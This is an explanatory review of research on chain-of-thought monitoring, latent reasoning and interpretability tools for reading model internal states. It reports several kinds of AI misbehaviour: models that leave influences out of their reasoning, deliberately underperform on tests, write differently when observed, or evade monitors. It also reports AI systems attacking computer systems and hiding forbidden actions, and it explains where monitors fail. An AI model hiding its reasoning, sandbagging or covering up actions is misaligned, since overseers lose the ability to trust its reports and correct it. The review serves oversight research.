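OpenAI's November 2026 study of chain-of-thought monitorability examined four possible influences: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models had written. Because monitorability is hard to measure directly, OpenAI instead measured how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how well it can control the content of its chain of thought when told to. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved performance without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase control over the content.

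OpenAI acknowledges that both substitutes are imperfect. A model that could solve a problem silently, or leave something out of its written working, may not do so. But their results agree, and OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

The study's measure of pretraining quality is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text:

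perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>)

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

Getting better at predicting text would plausibly make a model better at silent reasoning. People often write down results without the working, such as the total on an invoice or the answers at the back of a textbook. To predict these results, a model has to calculate them in its internal states, because the steps aren't written out before the answer.

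draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can do more without a chain of thought once developers have finished training them. The post describes better perplexity as causing the change, but a correlation between models is weaker evidence than that. Perplexity usually falls when developers use bigger models and more or better data, and any of these could be responsible. For planning purposes this may not matter much, since developers are going to keep improving all of them. draganover wants every leading company to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. With that relationship, a company could estimate how much a model will be able to do silently as soon as pretraining ends.

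Two months before the study, its co-author Jakub Pachocki gave a broader account of why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model from users mainly for the same reason that it avoided training the text, to protect it from pressure to look good. Pachocki lists three reasons why the company can no longer rely on the text as much:

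- Models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AI systems and use tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free of supervision.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

Only the last of these is about unwritten reasoning, and the November study supports it. The study's other proxy, models' control over the text they write, bears on the second. The evidence on such control has changed quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought and got worse with more training after pretraining, but the November study found that reinforcement learning can improve their control. Recent models sometimes write differently when they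 know they are being observed, though the AI Security Institute finds that they still struggle to keep chosen content out of very long reasoning. Neither proxy measures the mixing of reasoning with supervised conversation, which could make a chain of thought less honest without shortening it.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Unwritten reasoning can also affect an answer that comes with a full written explanation. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about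 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions.

These faithfulness figures mean that Claude's explanations usually left out a hint that had changed its answer. They don't mean that 75% of its reasoning was false or that it was trying to deceive anyone, though people often read too much into them. A hint like "the answer is A" is also so easy to use that the model can pick it up in a single pass, without needing to write anything about it.

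How much an observer can learn from a chain of thought also depends on what they are trying to detect. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) contrast two other results in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors reading the chain of thought reliably caught leading models cheating on programming tasks. Li and Siegel (2025) had mixed success using such monitors to catch models that deliberately did badly on a test. Cheating on a programming task usually takes some planning, whereas a model can give a wrong answer with hardly any.

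### Whether hard tasks force reasoning into the text

That difference is the basis of the main argument for trusting written reasoning. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives a short version of it, and it can be set out in three steps:

1. A task that needs more steps in a row than a transformer can do internally forces it to pass intermediate results through its text.
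2. Models write that text in language people can read.
3. So when a task is hard enough, a reader can see how the model did it, and the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour are hard.

In 2025 Scott Emmons and other researchers at Google DeepMind used this reasoning to explain the hint results. They argued that such failures had occurred only where the model didn't need its chain of thought, because it had already worked out its answer internally and added the text afterwards as a justification. When they tested models on tasks that did require written reasoning, monitors missed almost nothing.

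The theory of serial steps supports the first part of the argument, but the limit it describes can change. Earlier models would have had to write out their reasoning to solve a 40-minute competition problem, but Astra can solve some without writing. The claim that models write in readable language mostly holds for now, with exceptions such as o3's odd vocabulary.

Bürger and colleagues question the last step, the inference that if a model needs the text, everything important will be in it. They distinguish four levels of necessity and illustrate them with a model that diagnoses patients from their symptoms, laboratory results and characteristics such as age. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a patient's age affected the diagnosis.

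- *Level 0.* The model may not need a chain of thought at all, so whatever it writes could be a justification after the fact.
- *Level 1.* The model needs the chain of thought to reach the diagnosis, but not to take age into account. It might have to convert the laboratory results into familiar units in writing, and then factor in the patient's age in a single pass.
- *Level 2.* The effect of age is bound up with the written reasoning, for example by slightly biasing many of its steps.
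- *Level 3.* Taking age into account requires a certain number of passes in a row devoted mainly to age.

The argument from necessity is most convincing at Level 3. Bürger and colleagues looked for failures at the lower levels, using four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. They chose difficult classification tasks with many possible answers, so that the models would seldom guess correctly. They counted a chain of thought as necessary only if the model answered correctly less than 1% of the time without one.

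They then removed one piece of information at a time, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still gave the right answer. From this they calculated the smallest share of correct answers that the information must have influenced:

R = (p<sub>with</sub> − p<sub>without</sub>) / p<sub>with</sub>

Here p<sub>with</sub> is how often the model answers correctly with the information, and p<sub>without</sub> is how often it answers correctly without it. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when the record gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then R is 0.10 / 0.50, so the patient's sex must have contributed to at least 20% of the correct diagnoses. If the chain of thought includes this influence in only 1% of correct diagnoses, it reveals at most a twentieth of the cases where the patient's sex contributed.

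On one difficult medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the chain of thought was necessary, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models' written reasoning almost never identified either as a factor in the diagnosis. The models couldn't have reached these answers without writing, so the text can't have been merely a justification for an answer they already had. The researchers also found failures at Level 2.

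A patient's sex is often a good reason to favour one diagnosis over another, and a doctor might not mention it either. The method shows that an influence exists across many answers, but it can't identify which answers were affected. It also assumes that any influence large enough to measure was important enough to mention. Bürger and colleagues limited this problem by ignoring differences of less than eight percentage points, but not everyone will agree that a good explanation has to mention every influence above that threshold.

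Even so, the study's correction to the original argument matters for oversight. Some misconduct requires only a slight bias in a model's choices. A model that favours one supplier, or does slightly worse on a safety test than it could, might need a long chain of thought for the task but never mention its reason for the bias. But to plan a break-in to a computer network, a model has to reason about the break-in itself for many steps. Bürger and colleagues expect monitors to be able to see such reasoning if it needs enough passes in a row, provided that developers haven't trained the model to make its reasoning look good, the model lacks strong control over what it writes, and the text is legible. This hypothesis is narrower than the original argument, and they haven't tested it.

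### Whether looping makes models harder to monitor

Looping means running the same layers of a model several times before it writes each token. If a model writes only what it can't do silently, looping should reduce what it writes. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested whether extra loops make models harder to monitor.

Wang and colleagues used two small models called Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, because they reason fairly well and let the user choose the number of loops. With the normal four loops, the larger model sends each token through its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. The researchers compared four, six and eight loops on eight kinds of task. In five of them, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition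 the model was supposed to take into account. They scored each model by how often its chain of thought acknowledged relying on this information, as a share of the minimum number of times the model must have relied on it. Bürger and colleagues used nearly the same calculation.

The number of loops made little difference to the score on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, extra loops lowered it when the researchers told the models to keep the information out of their reasoning. These are the scores for the smaller model under that instruction:

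| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The models solved about as many problems with eight loops as with four, so the drop wasn't simply a result of the extra loops confusing them. Changes in how much they wrote didn't fully explain it either. In some transcripts with more loops, the model worked out the answer and used the user's guess only to check it, or never mentioned the guess. But the biggest drop was on the logic task, which had only 50 questions. Eight loops is also twice the number these models normally use.

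Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no sign that the looped ones were generally harder to monitor. That agrees with Raschka's point that looping hides no more reasoning than the same depth of ordinary layers would. The comparison is noisy because the models also differed in training data and in how they wrote.

These results don't explain why Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. The Ouro models are tiny by current standards, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights. Wang and colleagues say the other leading explanation is that Astra is more capable overall, and their experiment couldn't rule that out.

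### Keeping more of the reasoning in the text

Developers have some choice about how much a model writes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found in December 2025 that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and that those that reasoned for longer were easier still. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of good behaviour it leaves alone, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. By this measure, a smaller model that reasons at length can be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger one that reasons briefly, but the smaller model has to write many more tokens to reach the same result. These findings predate Astra, which may need less text than any of the models in the study.

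Developers could also train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty left after someone reads the chain of thought C. The reward rises as the chain of thought reveals more about what the model will do. This training doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to evade one.

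The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, including through training that shortened the text and training that taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the training made unsafe answers easier to predict and the text more relevant to the final answer. The method breaks OpenAI's rule against training the chain of thought, but is meant to avoid the usual harm. Text that helps predict a model's answer may still not give the reason for it. For example, a model could write an explanation that points clearly to the correct diagnosis without mentioning that the patient's sex influenced its answer.

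## Whether a model's internal states can be put into words

People can still follow reasoning that a model never writes down if they can translate its internal states into words. Bai and colleagues did this for a small multiplication network, finding both the running sums in its internal states and the method behind them. But a researcher can find a result without finding the method. If a researcher finds 29,842 in a model's internal state while it multiplies 347 by 286, they know what the model has computed so far, but not that it added 27,760 to 2,082 to get there.

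*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of transparency. A model has variable transparency if people can understand snapshots of its state partway through a computation. It has algorithmic transparency if people can use those snapshots to reconstruct the process that produced the output.

### A model that drafts a whole passage at once

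DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, where Engels and colleagues work. It has almost the same layers as Gemma 4, an ordinary Google model, but it doesn't write one token after another:

1. The software fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens.
2. The model reads the whole canvas and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability at every position.
3. The software keeps the tokens the model is fairly sure of and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
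4. The model reads the revised canvas, and the cycle repeats up to 48 times, though 12 to 16 is usual.

If the answer needs more room, the model finishes one canvas and starts another.

People can read the canvas at every step. But the model also passes a list of numbers for each position i from one step to the next, and this list isn't text:

s<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>v</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(v) × e<sub>v</sub>

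Here p<sub>i</sub>(v) is the probability of token v at that position, and e<sub>v</sub> is the list of numbers that represents v inside the model. If the model gives "8" a probability of 60% and "9" a probability of 40%, the canvas can show only one, but s<sub>i</sub> is a 60:40 blend of both. The model can therefore weigh several options without the finished text showing that it did.

These blends are why DiffusionGemma looked opaque. Its opaque serial depth, the longest computation it can do without passing through a readable step, depends heavily on whether people can read them:

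| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26 billion weights) | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the blends are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the blends are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The largest figure assumes all 48 steps, so the usual depth would be about a third of that.

To test whether the blends were readable, Engels and colleagues removed most of their content. At every position and step, they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and set the rest to a uniform value. The model did as well as before on coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, so on average it hadn't needed the removed content.

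They then examined the surviving tokens, using 800 prompts that people had written to chatbots. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched, or were close in meaning to, the final token at the same position or a nearby one. The blends were mostly early guesses at the finished text, which is a good reason to prefer the lower depth figure. Engels and colleagues admit that the argument isn't conclusive, because a reader could mistake opaque or deceptive reasoning for a harmless guess.

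The result also owes a lot to the design. A blend is an average of token representations, so it stays close to words.

### Reasoning out of order

The process was harder to follow than the snapshots. In an ordinary model, a token can depend only on the tokens before it, so the order of the text limits what could have influenced what. On a canvas, any token can influence any other. Engels and colleagues watched DiffusionGemma work through individual prompts and found several patterns that an ordinary model can't produce:

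- *Planning the length first.* Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model was almost certain after one step that its answer would end by about position 55, although it hadn't yet chosen most of the words. The answer came to 50 tokens.
- *Correcting an earlier answer.* Asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, answer first, the model put down 9. It worked out the square roots further along the canvas, then went back and changed the answer to 8. (Nine would be right if 400 itself counted.)
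- *Writing code from the middle.* It often wrote the main loop of a function before the variables and comments above it.
- *Smearing.* When the model knew it would need the word "bracket" but not where, it spread the probability over many neighbouring positions. In the squares problem it briefly held two versions of a whole sentence, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single digit.

The two sentences the model held at once differed mainly in their spacing, so this example does not show a hidden search through rival lines of thought. Engels and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes holds sentences with quite different meanings, but they found no convincing example.

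Another case matters more for oversight because the model's reasoning depended on a digit that was visible in its drafts but not in its finished answer. The researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. The model often wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next terms, and replaced it with "Gold" only after those terms had stopped changing.

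In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, a summary of the study, Engels and colleagues still consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than ordinary models. So far this hasn't made it noticeably harder to monitor. They ran the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, in which a monitor reads a model's response and tries to tell, for instance, whether something in the prompt influenced the response. Monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter, which usually makes a model harder to monitor.

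The comparison is weakened because most of the responses took many canvases, and the model writes canvases in order, so over a long response it behaves much like an ordinary model. The tests could miss reasoning that happens within one canvas, and a future model with a larger canvas could fit far more reasoning into it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) offers a more pessimistic guess, that text diffusion models will turn out to reason much less legibly than models with a true chain of thought. DiffusionGemma is one piece of evidence against this, but its design favours readability.

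### Decoding latent steps

Coconut is a harder case because its latent steps don't pass through anything built out of words. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and a related design, CODI. CODI trains a model to solve problems both in writing and in latent steps, and pushes the latent version's internal state at a key token towards the written version's. The researchers trained GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion weights with each design, using six latent steps.

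Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the models needed the latent steps at all. On two sets of logic puzzles, removing all six steps almost never changed the answer. On one of those sets, Coconut had earlier beaten a written chain of thought, apparently by searching many branches at once. To find where this advantage came from, they trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent steps, so all three modes shared the same training. Coconut then did no better with latent steps than without them, and CODI's results differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The models had apparently benefited from training on worked solutions, not from the latent steps. They may still do some kind of search while reading the question, but the results on these puzzles are no longer evidence that they search during the latent steps.

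On arithmetic word problems, the models did need latent steps. In one problem, Carmen does 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model has to find the total time. For each latent step, the researchers listed the ten tokens closest to the internal state. In one Coconut model, the top token was 30 (the minutes for the crosswords) at an early step, 40 (the minutes for the sudokus) at a later one and 70 (the total) at the last.

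A program then searched the lists for a complete correct solution, with every number appearing before the results that depended on it. It could also use numbers from the question. The ranges cover the four models:

| What the program looked for | How often it found it |
|---|---|
| A correct solution, when the model answered correctly | 65–93% |
| A correct solution, when the model answered wrongly | 24–36% |
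| Any of five solutions to unrelated problems | 2–8% |

The program rarely found unrelated solutions in the lists, so they weren't broad enough to match whatever it searched for. But three of the four models stored little more than results. When the program couldn't take numbers from the question, its success rate on questions those models answered correctly fell to between 8% and 17%.

The search needs a known solution, so it doesn't help when nobody knows how the model approached the problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tried a second method. They took the top number at each step, listed the calculations that could have produced it, and tested each one by changing a number in the question. If the 30 came from 10 × 3, changing the 3 crosswords to 6 should turn it into 60. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of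 three such tests, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower for Coconut on the larger Llama model.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a readable chain could be a sign that an answer is right. The states were hardest to read when the model had made a mistake, which is a problem for oversight because that is when people most want to know what it did. Both designs learned from written solutions, so it isn't surprising that their latent steps resembled those solutions. The researchers warn that these methods may not work on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

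### Training models to translate

A list of nearby tokens can reveal a number, but it can't easily express a thought such as "this request looks like a test". Some researchers have improved such lists. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* a better version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. Others train a language model to describe internal states in sentences. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool, the activation oracle, which is a lightly retrained copy of the model that answers questions about internal states placed in its prompt.

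The most prominent tool is the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in May. It works without any human-written answers about what a state means:

1. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an internal state in the place where a word would normally go. It writes four or five short fragments of English about it.
2. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the state.
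3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt state is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it closer.

The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original state, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average of all the states, and E means the average over many examples. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average state scores 0. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives scores between about 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Each NLA reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

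The two copies could score just as well with a shared private code as with English. To prevent this, the researchers first train the verbalizer on summaries Claude wrote of the text leading up to each state, then penalize it for drifting away from that style. They report that no such code has appeared so far.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on a popular coding benchmark, the translations indicated that Claude took the task for a test on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an AI auditor look for it. Without access to the training data behind the motive, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

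NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they write hundreds of tokens for every state they read. If an NLA were applied to every token of the 100-million-token hacking attempt that the AI Security Institute recorded, it would produce tens of billions of tokens of explanation.

Despite these limits, Anthropic has made translation a larger part of its safety work. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work by breaking them into components. The team now favours research that could improve safety at once or within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and tracing what caused it. Lindsey gives several reasons:

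- A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating states into text is proving tractable.
- Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
- Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

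Anthropic now runs monitors based on translation tools on its deployed models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams have in effect postponed full algorithmic transparency to work on problems they can make progress on now.

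### Fluent translations that may be wrong

NLA explanations sometimes include made-up details. In one of Anthropic's examples, the explanation attributed phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain them. Anyone can catch that kind of error by looking at the text, but there is no equivalent record for checking an explanation of the model's reasoning.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction score can't settle such claims, because text can identify a state without explaining it. Suppose an explanation links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the state, so deleting that claim or replacing it with a false one might hardly change the score.

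Some evidence supports the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from them one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, as it should. But deleting a false claim did more damage if the claim was related to the text, so an explanation can score better for claims that are only nearly right. The effects were noisy, and all the claims were about the text the model was reading, not about its reasoning.

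Training may make the problem worse. The Anthropic researchers found that the rate of invention stayed flat during training. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations from the standard method gained more unsupported details, even as they became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, evaluates an explanation against all the states that would fit it, not a single rebuilt state. On three families of open models, it limited the growth in unsupported details and was just as useful.

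A better check is to change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found an internal feature for Texas. They replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". In a similar test, an NLA explanation indicated that Claude planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the explanation, had the reconstructor build a state from each version, and added the difference to Claude's state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

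Another check is to replace the model's internal state with one from a different text. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies this check to a tool that ranks a fixed list of candidate concepts. If the ranking doesn't change when the state does, the tool is not using the state.

These tests can show that a translation picks out something real that affects the output, but not always what it is. In Anthropic's evidence that Claude recognizes tests, for example, the measure rose and fell as expected when researchers made prompts more or less realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing "this text looks artificial" would behave the same way, even if the model didn't believe that anyone was testing it. They add that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden aims. In the auditing experiment, the researchers knew the right answer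 because they had planted the motive.

A translation can also mislead without inventing anything if the model's concept has no name in English. Every state has ten nearest tokens, whatever it represents, and training keeps an NLA's writing close to the way Claude writes summaries. An unfamiliar concept would probably come out as the nearest familiar word, and the reader would have no obvious reason to doubt it. A longer description might do better, since English can describe many things it has no word for. But a score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variation between states unexplained. The unexplained part could be unimportant detail, or it could include the ideas that English expresses badly.

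The DiffusionGemma study suggests a way to test whether a description captures what a model needs from its internal state. Engels and colleagues discarded nearly everything that a few likely tokens couldn't express, and the model performed just as well. For an NLA, researchers could replace a model's internal state partway through a hard problem with the one rebuilt from the English description. If the model still reached the answer, the description must have contained what it needed. Failure would mean the description had left out something important, though that could be as ordinary as the exact digits of a running total.

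## Whether AI systems form the same concepts as people

Translating a model's internal states into English works best if the model's concepts are ones that people already have. A concept here is an internal variable that a reasoner uses to group cases and predict them. For example, a doctor uses the concept of measles to group patients who have a fever, a cough and a spreading rash, and to predict that their unvaccinated classmates will soon fall ill. An AI system that learned about illness from raw measurements alone might form the same concept, or it might group patients in a way that no doctor has thought of.

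### Why different minds might share concepts

The argument for expecting shared concepts has four steps:

1. The world contains regularities that make short descriptions of it possible. One virus causes the fever, the cough and the rash, so a single word can stand for all three.
2. A learner has limited memory, data and time. It predicts better if it finds these regularities than if it stores every observation separately.
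3. Learners in the same world face the same regularities.
4. So very different learners, including people and AI systems, will form many of the same concepts.

Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be hard if they didn't already group things much as their parents do. This gives the argument some support, but it is weak evidence about machines because babies and parents have similar brains.

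The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out in 1975 that two models can make the same testable predictions while using completely different internal variables. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee shared concepts, and anyone who argues that AI systems will form the same concepts as people also has to explain which concepts different learners should have in common.

### Natural latents and a biased coin

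Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer such an account. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, but that it doesn't observe directly. (This is the statistician's use of the word, and has nothing to do with latent reasoning.) Wentworth and Lorell divide some part of the world into two pieces, X₁ and X₂, and call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

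- *Mediation.* For someone who knows Λ, seeing X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Either piece alone is enough to work out Λ: H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero, where H is the uncertainty that remains.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone who doesn't know this flips it 1,000 times. The first 500 flips might give 292 heads, or 58.4%, and the second 500 might give 306, or 61.2%. With 500 flips the typical error is about two percentage points, so either half gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, which meets the redundancy condition. The first half also helps predict the second, but only because both depend on the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second half from the first, so the bias meets the mediation condition too. The result of the first flip is not a natural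 latent, because nobody can work it out from the second half.

Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example with numbers. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely at the start, seeing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, compared with 1 bit for a pure guess. Their main theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often. The idea is that anything both batches reveal must be recoverable from whatever explains the connection between them.

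The theorem matters most when there are two reasoners. Suppose Alice and Bob predict the 1,000 flips equally well. Alice keeps track of the bias, while Bob may use any latent that fully explains the connection between the two halves, such as the odds of heads (1.5 to 1) or a complete list of the first 500 flips. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can recover her latent from any that Bob might use if and only if hers is natural. She gets exactly 60% from the odds and roughly 60% from the list. Bob may not be able to recover his latent from hers, since a percentage doesn't determine a list of 500 flips. If both latents are natural, each can be recovered from the other.

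The theorem allows Bob to keep the list, but limited memory might force him to give it up. The list takes 500 bits to store, while the bias, rounded to the nearest percentage point, takes fewer than seven. A natural latent contains the least information that still explains the connection, so Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to use natural latents often. This is an intuition they haven't proved.

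The guarantee's most important condition for AI is that both reasoners make the same predictions. A system much more capable than people would predict things that they can't, and the theorem covers only the part of the world where the predictions agree. If the system's latents fully explained the connections in that part, they would have to contain people's natural latents. The theorem doesn't imply that people have any counterpart to the concepts the system uses for the rest.

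Natural latents also don't always exist. A natural latent must be something that can be learned from each piece alone, and it must account for everything the pieces have in common, as temperature does for separate regions of a gas. Even when a translation exists, it may be impractical to calculate. For example, the product of two large primes determines the primes, but finding them can be extremely hard.

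### Whether neural networks are converging

Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the best-known empirical case for convergence in 2024, when they proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis assumes an ideal representation of the world's true statistical structure and predicts that both image and text models approach it as they grow and improve.

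Huh and colleagues tested whether two models treat the same items as similar. For example, in a set of 1,000 captioned photographs, an image model's ten nearest neighbours for a photograph of a lighthouse, meaning the items with the most similar internal states, might include a windmill and a church tower. A language model that reads only the captions has its own list of ten. If three items are on both lists, the overlap is 30%, compared with about 1% by chance. They found that better language models overlapped more with image models, though even the best pairs reached only about 16%.

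Later studies have questioned what such scores mean. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making a network deeper or wider can raise its similarity scores even if it has learned nothing more in common with other networks. They corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that the lighthouse was no longer matched with its caption, and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. They therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

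This correction is in dispute. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction may have removed a real effect. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the best match, and correcting that maximum can eliminate the global trend. The paper concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

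Models with similar representations may still reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Their representations agreed most in the earlier stages of processing, before the models settled on an answer, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. On one common global measure of similarity, networks with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore came from the networks' shared design rather than from what they had learned.

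Researchers also disagree about how to interpret convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but raises the question of what the representations are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, and suggests that models may only be converging on a shared statistical model of their data.

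People produced most of those data, which is the biggest problem with using these results to support the convergence argument. A language model learns from text in which people have already sorted the world into lighthouses, measles and debts. An image model learns from pictures that people chose to take. Two such models may agree for the same reason that two students who used the same textbook agree. Concepts inherited from people are as convenient as independently discovered ones for anyone trying to read a present-day model's internal states, but they are poor evidence that a system trained on something else would form them too.

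Models of molecules and materials partly avoid this problem because they don't learn chemistry from encyclopedias, although people's theories still shape much of the data in this field, which often comes from quantum-mechanical calculations. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares scientific models with different designs, training tasks and kinds of input, using data on molecules, materials and proteins. Their representations were significantly aligned, and became more alike as the models got better at their tasks. This comparison is between models, not with people, and two models could share a way of grouping molecules that no chemist has a name for.

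### Learning physics from motion

Simple mechanics allows a closer comparison with human concepts, because physicists know the right laws and have more than one way of writing them. For a weight on a spring, with its mass and the spring's stiffness both set to 1, let x be the displacement and v the velocity. Physicists can start from the total energy, called the Hamiltonian, or from a different quantity called the Lagrangian:

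H = (v² + x²) / 2

L = (v² − x²) / 2

The two descriptions use different central variables and different rules for deriving the motion, but both rules give an acceleration of −x. The descriptions therefore make the same predictions, much as Quine had in mind.

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, tested which description neural networks would find. Their "AI scientists" are small networks, not language models that run laboratories. For each physical system, such as a pendulum or a planet in orbit, part of the network learns a single quantity comparable to H or L. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the motion by combining 172 mathematical terms built from that quantity. Fu and colleagues trained many copies from different random starting points.

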